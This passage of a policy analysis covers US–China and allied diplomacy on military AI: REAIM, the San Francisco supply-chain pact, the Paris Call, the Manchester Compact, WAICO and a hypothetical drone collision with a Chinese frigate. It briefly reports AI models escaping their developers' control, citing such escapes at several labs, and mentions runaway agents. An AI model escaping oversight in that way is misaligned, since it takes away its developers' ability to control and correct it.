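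Jin accuses Washington of preferring exclusive "small-circle" rules among its allies, which let it keep control of the technology and the vocabulary. He thinks China stayed out because "responsible use" is vague and because the text did nothing to offset the advantages of countries that developed military AI early, so it could lock in Western dominance. Jin acknowledges that China is catching up quickly and wants room to keep developing these systems.

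This is a reporter's account, and it mixes a complaint about fairness with an ordinary wish to avoid limits. The charge of exclusiveness fits an agreement among treaty allies much better than it fits REAIM, since China attended the REAIM summit and could have signed, as Kenya and Pakistan did. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the UN secretary-general's 2025 report on military AI also recorded a worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment rule-making. The UN report drew on submissions from many governments and organisations, so the worry cannot be dismissed as just a Chinese talking point.

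Beijing is open to discussing military AI. In September 2026, at China's annual defence conference, the Xiangshan Forum, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for security dialogues on AI and for shared rules and risk assessment. Business Standard notes that the Pentagon sent Cynthia Carras, its principal director for China, Taiwan and Mongolia. China evidently prefers to discuss the subject at a forum it hosts, while Washington prefers one where other countries cannot outvote it.

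Li's sentence on human control would fit easily into an allied declaration, so the lesson for an American negotiator is mostly about presentation. Beijing is more likely to accept such a sentence if it helps write it than if it receives a finished text with 40 Western signatures.

### Terms that do not match

NATO, the UN and REAIM still use the term "AI" rather than Washington's "super intelligence", or SI. In ordinary use, superintelligence means a machine far more capable than people, and the REAIM Pathways use the word in that sense. A Japanese duty officer might reasonably think that an "SI incident" had to involve a very advanced system, and so not report a collision caused by a cheap autopilot.

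Governments can resolve differences in terminology with one sentence. When the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on supply chains in November, they added a footnote noting that some signatories call the technology artificial intelligence (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). The same footnote would work in a notice to Beijing.

Agreeing on what people must do is harder. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the chair tried to combine the two preferred terms, "control" and "judgment", in the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Bruun and colleagues found growing support for the phrase in 2025, but governments disagreed about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan considered such control and judgment an implicit requirement of the law of war, while the United States considered them useful guidance. The United States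 and Austria could therefore both have agreed to the phrase and still followed different practices.

The governments' positions also did not always follow their alliances. The United States, China, Russia and Israel wanted to limit the talks to "lethal" weapons, while most other states wanted to drop the word. Japan, India and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon identify targets as well as select and attack them, while Britain thought selection already covered identification. On these points, American diplomats would have found it easier to agree with Beijing than to unite their allies, so requiring all the allies to approve a rule first might have delayed it.

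### Chips and the San Francisco pact

On 15 November 2026, four days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) lists its partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Of these, only Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea are treaty allies. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

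The signatories promised to work together to protect sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power supplies and communications. Sensitive technology means the goods, software and knowledge behind AI that would give "hostile actors" a significant military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage. The signatories also proposed five working groups, including one on AI security and resilience, and agreed to help enforce each other's technology controls.

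The declaration contains no rules for using military AI. It is partly meant to keep such technology away from China's armed forces, although it does not name China. Asked about it the next day, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning objected to "exclusive groupings" and to drawing lines by ideology. The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative that now includes 24 countries, the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Taiwan did not sign in San Francisco, but Taiwan's membership gives Beijing another reason to dislike the group.

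Beijing may treat American safety proposals as part of the US campaign to keep advanced technology from China. The Americans organised other countries behind that campaign on Sunday, then wanted to discuss joint guardrails on Thursday. A Chinese company under threat of sanctions also has little reason to admit that its model escaped.

The pact did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and Mao said only that the two sides were in communication about it. Beijing may have decided that the talks mattered more than protesting the pact.

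Kimmel's idea of leaving export controls to separate economic talks would help, but Bessent and He Lifeng handle both trade and AI. The two governments partly separated the issues in September, when chip controls were not on the summit's agenda, according to The Business Times' *The Trump-Xi truce stops at AI; who gets caught in the middle?*. The newspaper also warns that if Washington forces countries to choose, more of them may switch to China's cheaper and more open models. Those countries would then share fewer systems with American forces and have less use for an allied rule on testing them.

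### Initiatives without Washington or Beijing

Other governments have started work of their own in 2026. Most of it concerns civilian AI, but some could be useful to armed forces.

#### The Paris Call

France gathered governments and companies on 9 November to agree on the Paris Call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as initial signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Neither the United States nor China signed, although Bessent joined the discussion, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*.

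The signatories want common methods for evaluating the most advanced models, especially for cyberattacks, chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and loss of control. They also want to classify AI incidents the same way and warn one another quickly. The Call has no provision on weapons or military operations, but its incident categories could still be valuable because a runaway agent in a government network looks much the same whether a company or an army launched it. If nine governments and several leading AI companies agree on a severity scale, Washington and Beijing could use it in their own channel.

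#### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and bad actors should not get access to AI. The compact has not been drafted yet, and the announcement does not mention weapons.

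Unlike the Paris Call, the compact would need both Washington and Beijing, since both belong to the G20. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. Trump may be harder to persuade. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) cites Trump's September post saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two months later he promised joint guardrails with Xi, so his objection seems to depend on who proposes them. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month, so the two leaders could discuss them there.

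#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

In July, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi presented it as an answer to the Global South. The founders include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

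WAICO is the only one of the three that explicitly excludes military matters. Article 3 of its founding agreement limits it to civilian AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Its members would coordinate technical standards and rules. It needs only three ratifications to begin work, but Magliveras warns that if few others followed, it would be little more than an arrangement between a handful of states.

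The exclusion does not keep civilian and military AI separate, because armies buy civilian models and build on civilian standards. If WAICO's members adopt Chinese formats for testing and record-keeping, their armed forces may eventually use them too. But the two camps overlap. Kenya and Pakistan endorsed the A Coruña text and later joined WAICO. Kenya will also host the next REAIM summit, where it could raise Chinese concerns in a process that Beijing has accused of being Western.

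### When an ally's drone hits a Chinese warship

Suppose a Japanese uncrewed patrol boat hits a Chinese frigate in the East China Sea without anyone ordering it to. The boat had lost contact with its base and was steering itself with software that Japanese and American engineers had developed together. Two more boats with the same software are a few kilometres away.

In the first minute, the Chinese captain knows that something has hit the ship and can see the other two boats on radar. The captain cannot tell whether they are Japanese or American, whether people are steering them, or whether they carry explosives. The standard signals that navies agreed on in 2014 are of little use if nobody aboard can answer them. The operator in Japan knows only that the first boat has stopped responding.

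No hotline works fast enough to influence what the captain does next, because the captain might open fire on the other boats before anyone in Tokyo can make a call. Only arrangements made beforehand can help at this stage. The boats could show lights or transmit a code that identifies their owner, and their software could make them stop or turn away after losing contact. A rule about distance between vessels would have made the approach look abnormal sooner.

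The Japanese operator reports the loss within a few minutes. Tokyo knows more than Washington does and can use its own defence hotline to Beijing, which opened in 2023. But Beijing may suspect American involvement in the software or the mission and want to hear from Washington as well.

The US–China incident channel is open only to those two governments, so Tokyo cannot use it. It is also unclear whether the channel's terms cover an incident involving an ally's boat. In mid-November the channel was not yet working, and communication still depended largely on senior officials contacting each other directly, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). It would be about midday in Washington but 1 a.m. in Beijing, so an American official might have to wait for someone to wake He Lifeng.

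Without prior arrangements, the American official can truthfully say only that no American ordered the collision. If the official calls it an accident and Tokyo later finds signs of hacking, Beijing will trust the next message less. If the official says only that the boat was not American, Tokyo may wonder whether the United States is abandoning it.

Suppose instead that Washington and Tokyo had prepared. A Japanese duty officer would have the authority to tell the Americans immediately who owned the boat, whether a person was steering it, whether anyone had ordered the approach, and what the other boats would do next. Tokyo would already have agreed to let Washington pass these facts to Beijing. Both governments would then give the Chinese the same account, even if neither yet knew the cause.

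The Chinese still might not believe the message, but they can check part of it. If Tokyo says it is recalling the other two boats and the Chinese frigate's radar shows them turning for home, the message becomes somewhat more credible. Logs would persuade them less, because someone could have altered the copies in Japan, and the originals may be in the water or aboard the frigate.

China could provoke such encounters to learn how Japanese boats behave when they lose contact, and its navy could learn something from every honest message Japan had prepared. Tokyo would therefore want to limit the first message to what prevents retaliation and leave technical details for later.

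Over the following days, engineers might find that a recent update caused the fault and that dozens of American boats run the same software. Washington would then have to ground or fix its boats and decide whether to tell Beijing, since doing so would reveal a weakness in both fleets. The fault would be much easier to trace if the allies had kept common records of which software version each boat was running.

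A declaration of principles would have made little difference that night. Testing might have prevented the collision, but only if it had covered what the boat does when it loses contact near another ship.

### Which talks should come first

If Washington settled a position with its allies before approaching China, it would know what their forces could do and would avoid making promises on their behalf. Allies would also have less reason to suspect a private deal. But the process could take years, as NATO's certification standard did, and Beijing would receive a finished text from the kind of group it distrusts. When many governments draft a text, they can also remove the clause that matters most to a rival, as they did with the clause on nuclear weapons in 2023.

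Talking to China first is quicker and makes it easier for Beijing to claim part of the credit. This approach produced the Lima sentence and the hacking promise. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, published the day before Xi's visit to Washington, argued that the two governments should build channels before the dangers become harder to ignore. It listed escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot, so both countries already have incidents to report.

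Allies run into trouble when they have to carry out what the United States and China agreed. After Shenzhen, they could not adapt their own rules to a promise that Bessent had described in three ways. If the promise covers American commanders in a joint headquarters, a Japanese or Australian officer there would need to know which wording applies before the next operation starts.

Hass and Kahl recommended parallel talks, and Washington showed in the week of the San Francisco pact that it can deal with its partners and Beijing at the same time. But that week is weak evidence for their proposal, because the partners were discussing supply chains and there is no sign that anyone used the occasion to ask them about guardrails for military AI.

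The two tracks need not produce the same text, and the order of talks can vary by issue. Washington could negotiate a nuclear promise with Beijing first, as long as it told London and Paris beforehand. For a channel on collisions at sea, it should agree with Tokyo and Manila on what the channel covers before telling Beijing. Those allied consultations could take weeks rather than years. A broad declaration aimed at undecided governments would benefit from involving China early in the drafting, even if Beijing later refused to sign.

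This division of work requires American government departments to coordinate with each other, which may be harder than coordinating with Japan. The Treasury negotiates with Beijing on AI, the State Department runs Pax Silica, and the Pentagon works with AUKUS. If Bessent and He Lifeng define an incident without asking how AUKUS partners record one, American officers might have to report the same collision in two incompatible ways.
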